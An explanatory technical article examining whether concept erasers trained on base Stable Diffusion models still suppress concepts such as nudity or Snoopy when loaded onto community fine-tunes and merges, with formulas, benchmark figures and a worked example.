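# Do concept erasers trained on a base Stable Diffusion model still work on its fine-tunes and merges?

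## Base models, their fine-tunes and merges, and concept erasers

Stable Diffusion is a family of models that generate images from a text description, called the prompt. Its developers published the model's weights, the hundreds of millions of numbers that training adjusts, so anyone can train the model further, mix it with other versions and share the result. A file of weights is called a checkpoint, and an officially released one is a base checkpoint. Stable Diffusion Art's *Stable Diffusion Models*, a beginner's guide, traces almost all the checkpoints on the sharing site Civitai to a few base models, including Stable Diffusion v1.5.

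A concept eraser is a change to an image generator that stops it from producing one chosen thing, such as an artist's style, a cartoon character or nudity. Researchers mostly train erasers on official releases, while many users run fine-tunes or merges of those releases. How well an eraser works on another model depends on how that model's weights differ from those of the model it was trained on.

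### How Stable Diffusion makes an image

Stable Diffusion has three parts: a text encoder, a U-Net and a decoder (Kim and Qi, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*). The text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. In the v1 releases, it is the text half of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The U-Net is a second network, which generates the image from random noise. It predicts the noise in its input, then the software removes some of that noise and runs the U-Net again. The hosting company DeepInfra uses 25 of these steps by default, according to its *Stable Diffusion v1-4 Model Card*. The U-Net works on a compressed "latent" version of the image, which *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) showed takes far less computing than working on pixels. The decoder then expands the finished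 latent into a picture.

The prompt reaches the U-Net through its cross-attention layers, which mix the text vectors into the image at every step. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared these layers with the U-Net's other layers as it generated images of cars. The cross-attention layers' contribution depended on the word "car" being in the prompt, while self-attention layers, which relate parts of the image to one another, contributed car features whether or not the word was there. So the model draws a concept partly from its name in the prompt and partly from the image as it forms.

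One more piece of machinery matters for erasers. At each step the software asks the U-Net for two noise predictions, one with the prompt c and one with an empty prompt ∅, and exaggerates the difference:

ε(x, ∅) + s · [ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅)]

Here x is the noisy latent, ε is the predicted noise, and s is the guidance scale, a number above 1 (DeepInfra's default is 7.5). This method, called classifier-free guidance, pushes the image towards what the prompt describes.

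### Fine-tunes, DreamBooth and LoRA

Let W stand for all the weights of a base checkpoint. Someone who trains it further on new pictures shifts those numbers, and the result is

W + Δ

where Δ is simply the new weights minus the old. Any checkpoint with the same architecture fits this formula, so the formula by itself promises nothing about how large Δ is or which layers it touches.

*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) produces a Δ from three to five photographs of one subject, such as a particular dog, each captioned "a [identifier] [class noun]". The identifier is a rare token with almost no prior meaning, because the model would first have to unlearn the usual sense of an ordinary word such as "unique". Training every layer gave the best likeness, but it also made the model gradually lose the ability to draw other dogs, an effect the paper calls language drift. To counter this,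 the method also trains on about 1,000 pictures of "a dog" generated by the original model. The total loss is the error on the subject's photographs plus λ times the error on the generated pictures. With λ = 1, about 1,000 training steps sufficed, which took roughly five minutes for Stable Diffusion on one NVIDIA A100 processor. After training, prompts containing the identifier produce the subject in new scenes. On a similarity score computed with the vision network DINO, the Stable Diffusion version reached 0.668, against 0.774 for real photographs of the same subjects.

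LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, restricts Δ to a form that takes up little space. For a weight matrix with m rows and n columns, the change is the product of an m × r matrix and an r × n matrix, where the rank r is small. A rank-64 LoRA for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix holds 128,000 numbers, compared with a million in the full matrix. The LoRA is stored in its own file, and the user chooses how strongly to apply it. DeepInfra offers this setting as "Lora Scale", with a default of 1. The maker of DreamShaper, one of the community checkpoints described below, suggested 0.35 for certain anime-style LoRAs in notes copied to the page *DreamShaper-v8_cn*. A LoRA can also be merged permanently into a checkpoint. The maker of *Fantasy bg*, a model for fantasy landscapes, trained three LoRAs on three artists' work and merged them into an existing checkpoint. The LoRAs are now part of that model's Δ,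 so they can't be switched off by deleting a file.

### Merges

A merge needs no training at all, only arithmetic on files. The web interface by the developer AUTOMATIC1111 includes a merging tool with two formulas. "Weighted sum" takes a share of each parent. If both parents are fine-tunes of the same base, W + Δ_A and W + Δ_B, then shares of α and 1 − α give

α(W + Δ_A) + (1 − α)(W + Δ_B) = W + αΔ_A + (1 − α)Δ_B

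The base comes through whole, because the shares add up to 1, while each parent's own training is diluted. At α = 0.5 each contributes half of its change. (Half of the change in the weights, that is. The network is not linear, so the pictures need not look half-changed.)

"Add difference" works on three checkpoints:

A + α(B − C)

C is usually the base model from which B was trained. B − C is then Δ_B, and with A = W + Δ_A the result is W + Δ_A + αΔ_B, which keeps all of A's own training. If C is not B's base, B − C also includes the difference between B's base and C. Hobbyists use the formula at full strength (α = 1). For example, the recipe for *DreamShaperRemix* is an "Add Difference 1.0" with DreamShaper 8 as the primary model.

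Merges are often made from other merges, and the shares multiply. Mythspire, in *SweetTooth V1 (merge)*, gives an unusually full recipe for a checkpoint based on SDXL, a later and larger version of Stable Diffusion. The checkpoint's U-Net, which generates the image, is 70% one merge and 30% another. Each of those merges combines two checkpoints in a 60/40 split, so the four checkpoints contribute 42%, 28%, 18% and 12%. The text encoder, which processes the prompt, comes entirely from the first of the four. An eraser that reacts to text vectors therefore has to work on models whose text encoder and U-Net can have different ancestries.

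### Four community checkpoints

ChilloutMix, Realistic Vision, DreamShaper and Protogen are well-known checkpoints derived from Stable Diffusion v1. Most of what is known about how they were made comes from model cards, which uploaders write themselves, and some uploaders are much more open than others.

Protogen x3.4 has the most detailed record, but that record contradicts itself. The text of darkstorm2150's model card, *Protogen x3.4 (Photorealism) Official Release*, describes a model that started from Stable Diffusion v1.5 and was fine-tuned on "various high quality image datasets". The card's table of merging data instead attributes the whole of x3.4 to nine other checkpoints, led by seek_art_mega (42.76%) and modelshoot (24.44%). Plain v1.5 is not among them. A description reproduced on PromptHero's page of the same title helps explain the odd decimals, since it gives x3.4 as Protogen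 v2.2 plus 5% each of four models. Four successive 5% merges would leave 0.95⁴, or 81.45%, of v2.2, and the table's figures match that exactly, including the order in which PromptHero lists the additions. So x3.4 looks like a pure merge, with any fine-tuning done earlier, on the models that went into it. The two sources still differ on one ingredient, a model named RPG, which is version 3 in the table and a beta of version 2 on PromptHero.

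DreamShaper 8 has a shorter model card, *Dreamshaper 8*, in which Lykon describes the model as a fine-tune of v1.5 without naming any training images or parent models. But in older notes in *DreamShaper-v8_cn*, Lykon introduced the first version as "my mix model", which suggests merging. It is unknown how much of that mix remains in version 8. Lykon's version notes also list "NSFW" (sexual or otherwise explicit material) among version 7's improvements, and version 8 builds on version 7.

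The maker of Realistic Vision, SG161222, describes it as "based on SD1.5" in the text reproduced under *Realistic Vision V5.1*, and thanks the creators of 18 other models, without whom "it would not have been possible". Those models include Protogen x3.4 and a checkpoint named Uber Realistic Porn Merge. SG161222 does not say that they were merged into Realistic Vision, or in what amounts, though the credits suggest it.

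ChilloutMix's maker describes it as a merge of Basilmix, by the user nuigurumi, with photorealistic checkpoints, two of them from a series named PoV Skin Texture. The maker recommends it for sexual images, but doesn't give the proportions of the merge or mention an official release. ChilloutMix also inherits its licence terms from Dreamlike Diffusion 1.0, which makes that model another ancestor.

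Tests of an eraser on these four models are not independent trials, because Realistic Vision's card acknowledges Protogen x3.4, and both models are linked to the checkpoints Analog Diffusion and HassanBlend. Several of the models' makers also wanted more nudity, or at least accepted it, so Δ may well work directly against a nudity eraser. The model cards alone are not enough to calculate the size of this effect.

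### Two ways to erase a concept

Before erasers, the obvious remedy was to clean the training pictures and start again. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 did this for explicit images, at a cost of 150,000 GPU-hours. When Gandikota and colleagues ran 4,703 test prompts from a benchmark of inappropriate requests, a detector still found exposed body parts in 417 of the new model's images, against 796 for v1.4. Their alternative, Erased Stable Diffusion or ESD (March 2023), fine-tunes the existing U-Net and needs only the concept's name. It uses two copies of the model, one of them frozen. The frozen copy makes two noise predictions, with the name and with the empty prompt, and the other copy trains until its own prediction for the name matches

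ε(x, ∅) − η · [ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅)]

which is the guidance formula with the sign reversed. A prompt for Van Gogh now steers the image away from Van Gogh, and a larger η steers it harder. Training took 1,000 steps on v1.4. Gandikota and colleagues changed only the cross-attention layers when they wanted to erase a named style (ESD-x), and only the other layers for nudity, which can turn up in images whose prompts never mention it (ESD-u). ESD is old by the field's standards but still serves as a yardstick: *FlowErase-RL* (2026) and *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) both include it among their baselines.

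ESD produces a new checkpoint, W plus an erasing Δ. Gandikota and colleagues consider this its great advantage, since a user who has the weights cannot simply switch the eraser off, as happened with the safety filter that came with the first Stable Diffusion. But only the edited checkpoint is protected. A DreamShaper made from unedited weights still has the concept, and its operator would have to run the training again to erase it. (Add-difference arithmetic could in principle transfer the edit to another model, since it is a Δ like any other.) Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, object that such model-specific erasure takes more work with every new model and every new list of forbidden concepts. They left W alone and trained a separate eraser adapter, the semi-permeable membrane or SPM, which is in effect a LoRA of rank one. Its training target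 resembles ESD's in that the concept's name should produce what the model would draw for a surrogate concept, often the empty prompt. A second loss term keeps the output for other concepts close to the original. The adapter can be as small as 0.0005 times the model's size, and an operator can remove it, combine it with others, multiply its effect by a strength γ, or load it onto a different checkpoint.

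That last use is doubtful, because an adapter trained on W may not suppress its concept on W + Δ. Training fits the adapter's weight change, E, only to W, but loading it onto a derived checkpoint gives W + Δ + γE. In practice Δ often includes more than the changes from a single fine-tune, because v1.4 and v1.5 were each trained from v1.2, v1.4 for 225,000 further steps according to the model card *stable diffusion* and v1.5 for 595,000 according to the *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*. An eraser trained on v1.4 and loaded onto Realistic Vision therefore has to work despite the differences between v1.4 and v1.5 as well as everything that SG161222 and any contributing model makers added. The official v1 releases share one fixed CLIP text encoder, so the prompt "Van Gogh" produces the same vectors in v1.4 and v1.5, but a community checkpoint may have altered the encoder too.

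## What counts as transfer, and how to measure it

An eraser trained on one checkpoint transfers if loading it onto another, without further training, also stops the second model from drawing the concept or makes it do so much less often. A claim of transfer should state the strength γ, since a higher γ can suppress the concept more but do more damage to other pictures.

For the SPM, Lyu and colleagues write the loading step as a formula for each layer. If x is the layer's input and W̃ is its weight matrix in the new model, the layer's output becomes

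W̃x + γ(v_reg · x) v_sig

The second term is the eraser's weight change, γE, applied to x. The product v_reg · x is large when the input points in the direction learned for the concept, and v_sig is the correction that the layer then adds to its output. Neither vector depends on W̃. Lyu and colleagues tested transfer in this sense when they loaded SPMs from v1.4 onto ChilloutMix, Realistic Vision and DreamShaper.

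### Moving a file or repeating a method

Researchers use "transfer" both for moving a finished eraser file to another model (artefact transfer) and for rerunning the same erasure procedure on each new model (method portability). From here on, "transfer" means artefact transfer, because only that lets a platform train an eraser once and reuse it.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEED*, describe their results on DreamShaper, Realistic Vision, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 as evidence of "transferability". The evidence consists of sample images. SPEED involves no training. It solves an equation for a change to the cross-attention layers that makes the target's name produce the output of a surrogate concept ("Snoopy" might become "dog") while the outputs for other concepts stay put. The solution for each layer is

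W(C_* C₁ᵀ − C₁C₁ᵀ)PQM

where C₁ holds the text vectors of the target, C_* holds those of the surrogate, and P, Q and M are matrices that protect other concepts. The first factor, W, is the layer's own weight matrix in the model that SPEED is editing. P depends on W too, because the method uses W to pick the concepts that most need protecting. Applied as written, then, the formula gives a different change for every checkpoint, which makes the DreamShaper and Realistic Vision results method portability. On SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 they could hardly be anything else, since the layers have different shapes, and Li and colleagues say that they adapted the method for Stable Diffusion 3.

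As with an ESD edit, someone could still save the change E that SPEED computes for v1.4 and add it to DreamShaper, which would be artefact transfer. If the edit works perfectly on the base, then E·C₁ = W·C_* − W·C₁. When E is added to a derived checkpoint with weights W + Δ and the same text encoder, the target's name produces W·C_* + Δ·C₁, whereas an edit computed on that checkpoint would produce W·C_* + Δ·C_*. The error is Δ(C₁ − C_*), which is zero if the fine-tune changed the layer's output for "Snoopy" and "dog" by the same amount.

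Repeating a method can take only seconds. SPEED erased 100 celebrities from v1.4 in five seconds. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports 4.3 seconds for 100 concepts. Its method rotates the weights instead of adding to them, and also calculates the rotation from the model's own weights. A single SPM takes 1.2 GPU-hours to train. An operator who has the weights and is willing to edit them may therefore have little need for artefact transfer, at least to save computing time.

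### Which models can load an eraser

An eraser adapter only fits a model whose layers have the right shapes. For a layer with n inputs and m outputs, v_reg has n entries and v_sig has m. Stable Diffusion v1.4, v1.5 and their fine-tunes and merges all match. Stable Diffusion v2.1 and SDXL do not, because their text encoders produce longer vectors (1,024 and 2,048 entries, compared with 768 in v1) and the cross-attention layers that read those vectors are correspondingly wider. Lyu and colleagues report SPM results for both models, and these must come from SPMs trained anew on each. FLUX, a newer family of generators, has a transformer in place of the U-Net, so a v1.4 adapter has no corresponding layers to attach to. (HiRM, an eraser in the form of an altered text encoder, gets around this and can be used with FLUX.)

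Matching weight shapes guarantee only that the eraser file loads. Two models trained separately from different random starting weights could have identical shapes but unrelated weights, so an eraser from one would add meaningless corrections to the other. The reason to expect transfer is that fine-tunes and merges descend from the base model the eraser was trained on.

### Erasers on few-step models

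The best numbers on erasers across related models are in *Haste Makes Waste?* (Ziv and Sharif, 2026), though most of them concern method portability. Ziv and Sharif studied few-step models, which generate an image in one to four steps instead of the usual 28 to 50. Developers make these models by distillation, in which they train a "student" to reach images similar to those of a slower "teacher" in fewer, larger steps. The student usually starts from the teacher's weights. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo is a student of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Ziv and Sharif made their own student, FLUX SCFM, from FLUX Dev. It consists of FLUX Dev plus a rank-64 LoRA, so it is a derived checkpoint of the form W + Δ.

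They generated five images for each of 1,000 sexually explicit prompts and ran NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts, on the results. They applied three erasure methods to every model: ESD, UCE (an earlier relative of SPEED) and EraseAnything, which trains a LoRA and was designed for transformer generators. They searched for good settings to adapt the methods to these models. The table gives the percentage of images in which NudeNet detected nudity.

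| Model | Steps | No eraser | ESD | EraseAnything | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Large (teacher) | 28 | 24.3 | 8.2 | 14.8 | 18.5 |
| SD 3.5 Turbo (student) | 4 | 32.3 | 15.0 | 29.9 | 22.5 |
| FLUX Dev (teacher) | 50 | 25.6 | 5.7 | 8.2 | 21.1 |
| FLUX SCFM (student) | 4 | 32.8 | 8.4 | 16.3 | 27.8 |
| FLUX Schnell (teacher undisclosed) | 4 | 23.5 | 17.9 | 16.1 | 18.2 |

Every method left more nudity in the student than in its teacher. But each eraser was computed for the model on which Ziv and Sharif tested it, so the table shows how well the methods port but not whether an eraser file would transfer.

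Ziv and Sharif did test transfer in one further experiment, where they trained an EraseAnything LoRA on each teacher and loaded it onto the student. The transferred eraser didn't bring the student down to the erased teacher's level, but it came closer than an EraseAnything LoRA trained on the student itself. So an eraser trained on the parent model can, surprisingly, work better than one trained on the derivative.

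One possible reason is that the student gives erasers a less accurate signal of what to erase. ESD and related methods use the difference between the model's predictions with and without the concept's name. For "nudity", the cosine similarity between the student's difference and the teacher's (1 would mean the same direction, 0 no relation) was 0.64 for FLUX SCFM and only 0.30 for SD 3.5 Turbo. Ziv and Sharif largely blame classifier-free guidance, arguing that distillation builds its exaggeration into the student's weights, which distorts the difference. But in their own check, training EraseAnything on FLUX SCFM with the guidance turned down to 1 raised the share of images with nudity from 16.3% to 26.3%, which makes this explanation less convincing. They call their analysis a diagnosis and don't claim a full causal account.

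This is limited evidence about DreamShaper or Realistic Vision, because it covers one erasure method and one concept on two pairs of models. The students were also trained to run faster, not to change content, and for FLUX SCFM Ziv and Sharif filtered out training images that were likely to be explicit. Early in that distillation, the weight changes that made the model faster were almost perpendicular to those that would have erased nudity (the average cosine similarity stayed within 0.016 of zero). A community fine-tune whose maker wanted better nudes is a much harder test of transfer.

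### What the usual measures miss

The CLIP score is the similarity that the CLIP network assigns to an image and the concept's name, so a lower score suggests better erasure. It has no natural zero, and its scale varies between papers. For SPMs that erase Snoopy from v1.4, Lyu and colleagues report a fall from 74.4 to 55.5, while Li and colleagues report a fall from 28.5 to 23.7. A very low score can be a bad sign. The editing method RECE reached 18.4 on Snoopy, against 23.5 for SPEED, but in the samples that Li and colleagues show, it drew a landscape with no character in it. When they asked 30 people whether Snoopy was gone, the two methods did about equally well (98.9% and 98.2% of votes), so the five-point gap in CLIP score did not correspond to a difference in erasure that people could see.

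Lyu and colleagues also use CLIP to classify each image as either the target or the surrogate. The CLIP error rate is the share of images classified as the surrogate, so higher is better. For Snoopy it was 0.6% on plain v1.4, 20.1% with the SPM and 77.6% with ESD. By this measure, four in five of the SPM's images still looked more like Snoopy than like the surrogate, but Lyu and colleagues consider the erasure sufficient based on their sample images. The result depends heavily on the choice of surrogate, because CLIP has to assign even a picture of some other cartoon dog to one of the two labels.

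NudeNet is more concrete but covers only nudity, and researchers count its detections differently. Lyu and colleagues count exposed body parts, so one image can add several to the total, while Ziv and Sharif count images. The count also depends on the confidence threshold, which is 0.2 for Ziv and Sharif and 0.6 for Li and colleagues. Results also vary by detector. NudeNet flagged 8.2% of the images from SD 3.5 Large with ESD, while Stable Diffusion's original safety filter flagged 38.9%.

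All of these depend on the prompts, and ordinary prompts are an easy test. The attack success rate is the share of test prompts that still produce the concept, usually after an attacker has optimised them. SD 3.5 Turbo with ESD produced nudity in 15.0% of images for the explicit prompts above. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, which uses the model's weights to tune each prompt, it produced nudity for 70.6% of prompts, compared with 94.1% for the same model without an eraser. The attack starts from a different set of prompts, so only the last two figures are strictly comparable. Li and colleagues also use the term for prompts that nobody optimised, so tests that report an attack success rate can differ in difficulty. Prompts tuned to defeat an eraser on v1.4 may be poorly tuned for DreamShaper, so a low rate there could reflect a weak attack rather than a working eraser. The tester therefore has to rerun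 the attack on the derived checkpoint.

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is a measure of damage that compares two sets of images by the statistics of their visual features. A larger value means a bigger difference. Lyu and colleagues compared pictures of Mickey Mouse from before and after erasing Snoopy, and got an FID of 28.4 for the SPM and 129.1 for ESD. But FID doesn't show whether a change is harmful. Researchers also compute it against real photographs, where a lower value is better, and by that measure a model can improve after erasure. ESD lowered SD 3.5 Turbo's FID from 24.0 to 21.6, while HPSv2, a score trained on human preferences, got slightly worse.

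### Comparing the derived checkpoint with itself

As an invented example, suppose a base model produces a requested concept in 90% of images without the eraser and 10% with it. On a derived checkpoint, the same prompts produce the concept in 95% of images without the eraser and 40% with it. Someone selling the eraser could report this result as a drop of 55 percentage points on a model it wasn't trained for, while a critic could report that the eraser failed four times as often as on the base.

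The figure that makes sense of both is the 95%, the rate for the derived checkpoint with no eraser. Without it, a reader can't tell what the eraser did. If the derived checkpoint had drawn the concept in only 45% of images to begin with, a final rate of 40% would mean that the eraser did almost nothing. The 95% also helps to explain the shortfall. On the base, the eraser stopped eight ninths of the images that would have shown the concept. Had it stopped the same fraction on the derived checkpoint, 10.6% would have remained. So the slightly higher starting point accounts for less than one point of the rise from 10% to 40%, and the rest is lost effect. (This treats all the images as equally hard to suppress. A rate near 100% has little room to rise, so it can hide a concept that has become much stronger.)

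The few-step results show the same ambiguity in real data. ESD cut the nudity rate by more points in the students than in their teachers: 17.3 in SD 3.5 Turbo against 16.1 in its teacher, and 24.4 in FLUX SCFM against 19.9 in FLUX Dev. Ziv and Sharif conclude that ESD worked worse on the students, because more nudity remained in them. As a proportion of the starting rate, ESD's reduction fell from 66% in the teacher to 53% in the student for the SD 3.5 pair, but only from 78% to 74% for the FLUX pair. UCE removed a larger proportion from Turbo (30%) than from its teacher (24%), and left more nudity in Turbo only because Turbo started with more. EraseAnything clearly failed on Turbo, where it cut the starting rate of 32.3% by only 2.4 points.

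A platform that hosts a derived checkpoint needs to know how often the concept still appears with the eraser applied, because its users will see those images. Testing whether the eraser itself still works requires measuring the drop from the derived checkpoint's own rate without the eraser. The derived checkpoint without the eraser is also the right baseline for damage, because comparing DreamShaper with an eraser to plain v1.4 would mostly measure DreamShaper's own style.

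Training an eraser directly on the derived checkpoint, as Ziv and Sharif did, also provides a useful baseline. If that eraser also leaves 40%, the concept is hard to remove from this model, and the transfer did not weaken the erasure.

### What a full test reports

A transfer test that another researcher could interpret and repeat would report the following.

- Suppression on the base and on the derived checkpoint, each with and without the eraser, using the same prompts and random seeds. People should look at a sample of the images as well, given how often the automatic measures conflict.
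- Damage to other concepts on the derived checkpoint, both close relatives of the target and everyday subjects. Suppression alone can mislead badly. When Li and colleagues loaded SPMs for 50 celebrities onto v1.4 at once, a face recogniser found none of the erased celebrities, which looks like a perfect score. The model was producing only noise.
- The strength γ, and whether a prompt gate was setting it. Li and colleagues tested the Snoopy SPM with its gate and with γ fixed at 1. The CLIP score for Snoopy was 23.7 both times, but the FID for Mickey Mouse rose from 31.2 to 43.0 without the gate.
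- The prompts, including some that describe the concept without naming it and some that an attacker has optimised, along with the sampling settings. Cutting FLUX Dev from 50 steps to 16 raised its nudity rate with EraseAnything from 8.2% to 10.0%, with no change to the eraser.
- The number of derived checkpoints, their exact versions and what is known of their ancestry. A thousand images from one checkpoint give a precise answer about that checkpoint and very little information about the next one.

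## How an eraser adapter can work in a model it was not trained on

In each layer it covers, an SPM adds (v_reg · x) v_sig to the output, where x is the layer's input. Here v_reg acts roughly as a detector for the concept, and v_sig is the correction. The formula has no threshold, so the correction is proportional to the input's component along v_reg and is zero only when the input is perpendicular to v_reg.

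Lyu and colleagues put a pair of these vectors in the linear and convolution layers of the U-Net and leave the text encoder unchanged. They start v_sig at zero, so the adapter has no effect before training. To see whether one pair per layer was too few, they also erased Mickey Mouse with two, four and eight pairs. The CLIP score for Mickey was 71.9 without an eraser, 63.0 with one pair and between 62.0 and 62.7 with more, so the extra pairs made almost no difference on the base model.

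### What the training aims for

No single layer has a target of its own. Training looks only at the U-Net's final noise prediction and adjusts all the vectors together to change it. Let ε_tar be the frozen base model's prediction with the target's name as the prompt, ε_sur its prediction for the same noisy image with the surrogate concept, and ε′_tar the prediction for the target with the adapter switched on. The erasing loss is the average, over many noisy images, of

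‖ε′_tar − [ε_sur − η(ε_tar − ε_sur)]‖²

The expression in square brackets is the prediction that the adapter should produce. To see how far that is from what the base model does, write d for ε_tar − ε_sur, the difference that the concept's name makes. The base model predicts ε_sur + d. An adapter with zero loss would predict ε_sur − ηd, so its own contribution is

(ε_sur − ηd) − (ε_sur + d) = −(1 + η)d

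One d cancels the concept, and the remaining ηd pushes the prediction past the surrogate. Lyu and colleagues use η = 1 for most concepts, so a perfect eraser adds −2d. For nudity they use η = 3, so it adds −4d.

The overshoot could help with transfer. Suppose only a fraction f of the correction carries over to another model and d stays the same. The prediction is then ε_sur + [1 − f(1 + η)]d, which equals ε_sur when f = 1/(1 + η). With η = 1, the eraser can lose half its effect before any of the concept comes back, and with η = 3 it can lose three quarters.

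Trained SPMs probably have less margin than this. Raising η from 0.5 to 10 should increase the correction from 1.5d to 11d, but in Lyu and colleagues' test on Snoopy it lowered the CLIP score only from 57.5 to 50.6. Even at η = 10, CLIP classified 59% of the images as Snoopy rather than the surrogate. The CLIP score doesn't measure d directly, but these results suggest that the adapter falls well short of its target even on the base model.

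Classifier-free guidance amplifies any part of d that the eraser fails to remove. If the surrogate is the empty prompt and the adapter doesn't change the empty prompt's prediction, guidance multiplies the remainder by the scale s. At the common setting of s = 7.5, an eraser that leaves 0.2d produces a guided prediction of ε_sur + 1.5d, which still pushes towards the concept, though much less than the original 7.5d.

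Minimising the erasing loss alone would damage other concepts, so training adds an anchoring loss. It takes some other concept c and penalises the squared difference between the predictions for c with and without the adapter. The total is

L = L_era + λL_anc

with λ = 1,000 for most concepts and 100 for nudity. The training program draws c at random from the space of text vectors, with a probability proportional to

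(1 − |cos(c, c_tar)|)^α

where α is 1 by default. A concept whose vector has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the target is therefore eight times as likely to come up as one with a similarity of 0.9. Near-synonyms get little protection, which is deliberate. In Lyu and colleagues' sample images, the SPM for "Mickey" also removes "Mickey Mouse" but largely spares "mouse".

When Lyu and colleagues erased Mickey without anchoring or the prompt gate, the FID for pictures of a legislator was 60.6, a large change for a concept unrelated to cartoons. With anchoring, it fell to 27.3. Anchoring also raised the CLIP score for Mickey from 45.7 to 53.7, which looks like weaker erasure, although they attribute the increase to backgrounds and other parts of the picture.

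Both losses use only the base model's predictions, so the protection for other concepts, like the erasure, may fail on a fine-tune or merge.

### Two conditions for transfer

In a derived checkpoint, a layer has new weights W̃ and also receives a different input, x̃, because the layers before it have changed and perhaps the text encoder has too. With the eraser loaded, its output is therefore W̃x̃ + γ(v_reg · x̃) v_sig. For the eraser to work, two things have to be true of the new model:

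- Its internal signals must still trigger the detector. That is, v_reg · x̃ must be large when the model is drawing the concept. To avoid damage, it must also stay small the rest of the time.
- The correction must still point against the concept. Adding v_sig to this layer's output must move the final noise prediction away from the concept as the derived model draws it.

The direction of the correction depends on more than v_sig, because every later layer processes what this one adds. Let J̃ᵢ be the matrix that describes how a small change in layer i's output alters the derived model's final prediction. For small corrections, the eraser's total effect is approximately

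γ Σᵢ (v_reg,i · x̃ᵢ) J̃ᵢ v_sig,i

where the sum runs over all the layers with an SPM. On the base model, training shaped this sum to come as close as possible to −(1 + η)d. If the derived model's signals x̃ᵢ and matrices J̃ᵢ are close to the base model's, the sum stays close to −γ(1 + η)d. The eraser then subtracts roughly what it did before, and the outcome depends on whether the derived model's own difference d̃ is still close to d or has grown or turned.

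That closeness is plausible because the fine-tune started from the base model, and modest fine-tuning probably doesn't rearrange the model's internal directions. But small changes in many layers can add up, and the formula doesn't give a threshold for how much change is too much.

### A worked example

Suppose that η = 1, a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and the surrogate concept gives (0, 0) for both. A larger first output means more Snoopy in the picture, and a larger second output means more of an ordinary dog.

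In the base model, let W be the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. The input for "Snoopy" is (1, 0), so the output is also (1, 0), and d = (1, 0). An eraser with v_reg = (1, 0) and v_sig = (−2, 0) satisfies the erasing loss. Its detector outputs 1, so it adds (−2, 0), and the output becomes (−1, 0), which is −d. The input for an ordinary dog is (0, 1). The detector outputs 0 for it, so the eraser leaves the dog unchanged.

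We now load the eraser at γ = 1 onto two derived checkpoints. In checkpoint A, fine-tuning has made slight changes, so "Snoopy" is now (0.9, 0.2) and the rows of W̃ are (1.1, 0.1) and (0, 1). In checkpoint B, heavier training has moved "Snoopy" almost entirely to the second input, and W̃ now swaps the two inputs to compensate, with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0).

| Model | Signal for "Snoopy" | Output without eraser | Detector reading | Correction | Output with eraser |
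|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | (−2, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Checkpoint A | (0.9, 0.2) | (1.01, 0.2) | 0.9 | (−1.8, 0) | (−0.79, 0.2) |
| Checkpoint B | (0.1, 1) | (1, 0.1) | 0.1 | (−0.2, 0) | (0.8, 0.1) |

Both conditions hold in checkpoint A. An eraser trained on A would have had a target of (−1.01, −0.2). The transferred eraser misses that target slightly, but it still changes the Snoopy output from clearly positive to clearly negative.

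In checkpoint B, four fifths of Snoopy remains after erasure because the detector barely fires, even though the model draws Snoopy as well as it ever did. The correction v_sig still lowers the Snoopy output there, so it would work if the detector fired.

Raising the strength γ until Snoopy disappeared in checkpoint B would also ruin pictures of dogs. At γ = 5, the correction for "Snoopy" becomes (−1, 0), which brings the first output down to zero. But the input for an ordinary dog in this checkpoint is (1, 0), for which the detector gives 1. At the same strength, the eraser changes the dog's output from (0, 1) to (−10, 1).

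This example is simpler than a real checkpoint. An SPM has many detectors, some of which may keep working when others fail, and a complete swap of two signals is an extreme case. The example also leaves out the nonlinear parts of the network.

### What happened when researchers moved other adapters

Erasers are not the only adapters that people load onto models other than the ones they came from. Luo, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *LCM-LoRA*, trained a LoRA that cuts image generation to about four steps. They found that they could add it to a base model together with a LoRA for a painting style, using nothing but arithmetic:

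W + 0.8 E_style + 1.0 E_speed

This has the same form as W + Δ + γE, with the style LoRA as Δ and the speed-up adapter in place of the eraser. Luo and colleagues call LCM-LoRA a universal module that works on fine-tuned Stable Diffusion models without further training. They show sample images from SDXL as evidence that it can be combined with styles, but they give no scores for transfer. It is also universal only in a limited sense, since they trained separate adapters for v1.5, SDXL and SSD-1B, a smaller model distilled from SDXL. The v1.5 adapter has 67.5 million parameters, about 7% of the model's size, whereas an SPM is about 0.05%.

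Two papers from Qualcomm AI Research have actual measurements. Farhadzadeh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-X*, designed an adapter specifically to be easy to move. They use the singular value decomposition, which describes a weight matrix W as a set of input directions V, a matching set of output directions U, and a strength for each pair. LoRA-X leaves the directions alone and changes only the 320 largest strengths. To move the resulting weight change E to a model with directions Ũ and Ṽ, they project it onto that model's directions:

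ŨŨᵀ E ṼṼᵀ

The paper's condition for transferring an adapter is that the two models' layers have similar directions, measured by a score from 0 to 1. The similarity between v1.5 and Realistic Vision v3.0 was above 0.8. The paper also combines the layer scores into a transfer cost between 0 and 1, where higher means harder to transfer. This cost was below 0.5 within the v1.5 family and within the SDXL family, and higher between the two families.

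The projection sounds like an extra step that an SPM doesn't get, but in many layers it does nothing. If a weight matrix is square and has full rank, its directions span the whole space, and projecting onto them returns E unchanged. Most of the attention matrices in v1.5 are square. For those layers, moving a LoRA-X adapter to Realistic Vision amounts to adding the same numbers to the new weights, which is how an SPM loads too. (It also means that the similarity score would be exactly 1 for any two such matrices if it covered all their directions, so it is informative only for a subset of them or for matrices that aren't square.)

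On Realistic Vision, the transferred LoRA-X adapters scored about the same as adapters trained directly on that model. For a blue-flame style, the HPSv2 score was 0.332 after transfer and 0.331 with direct training. The corresponding scores were 0.329 and 0.319 for paintings, and 0.329 and 0.334 for origami.

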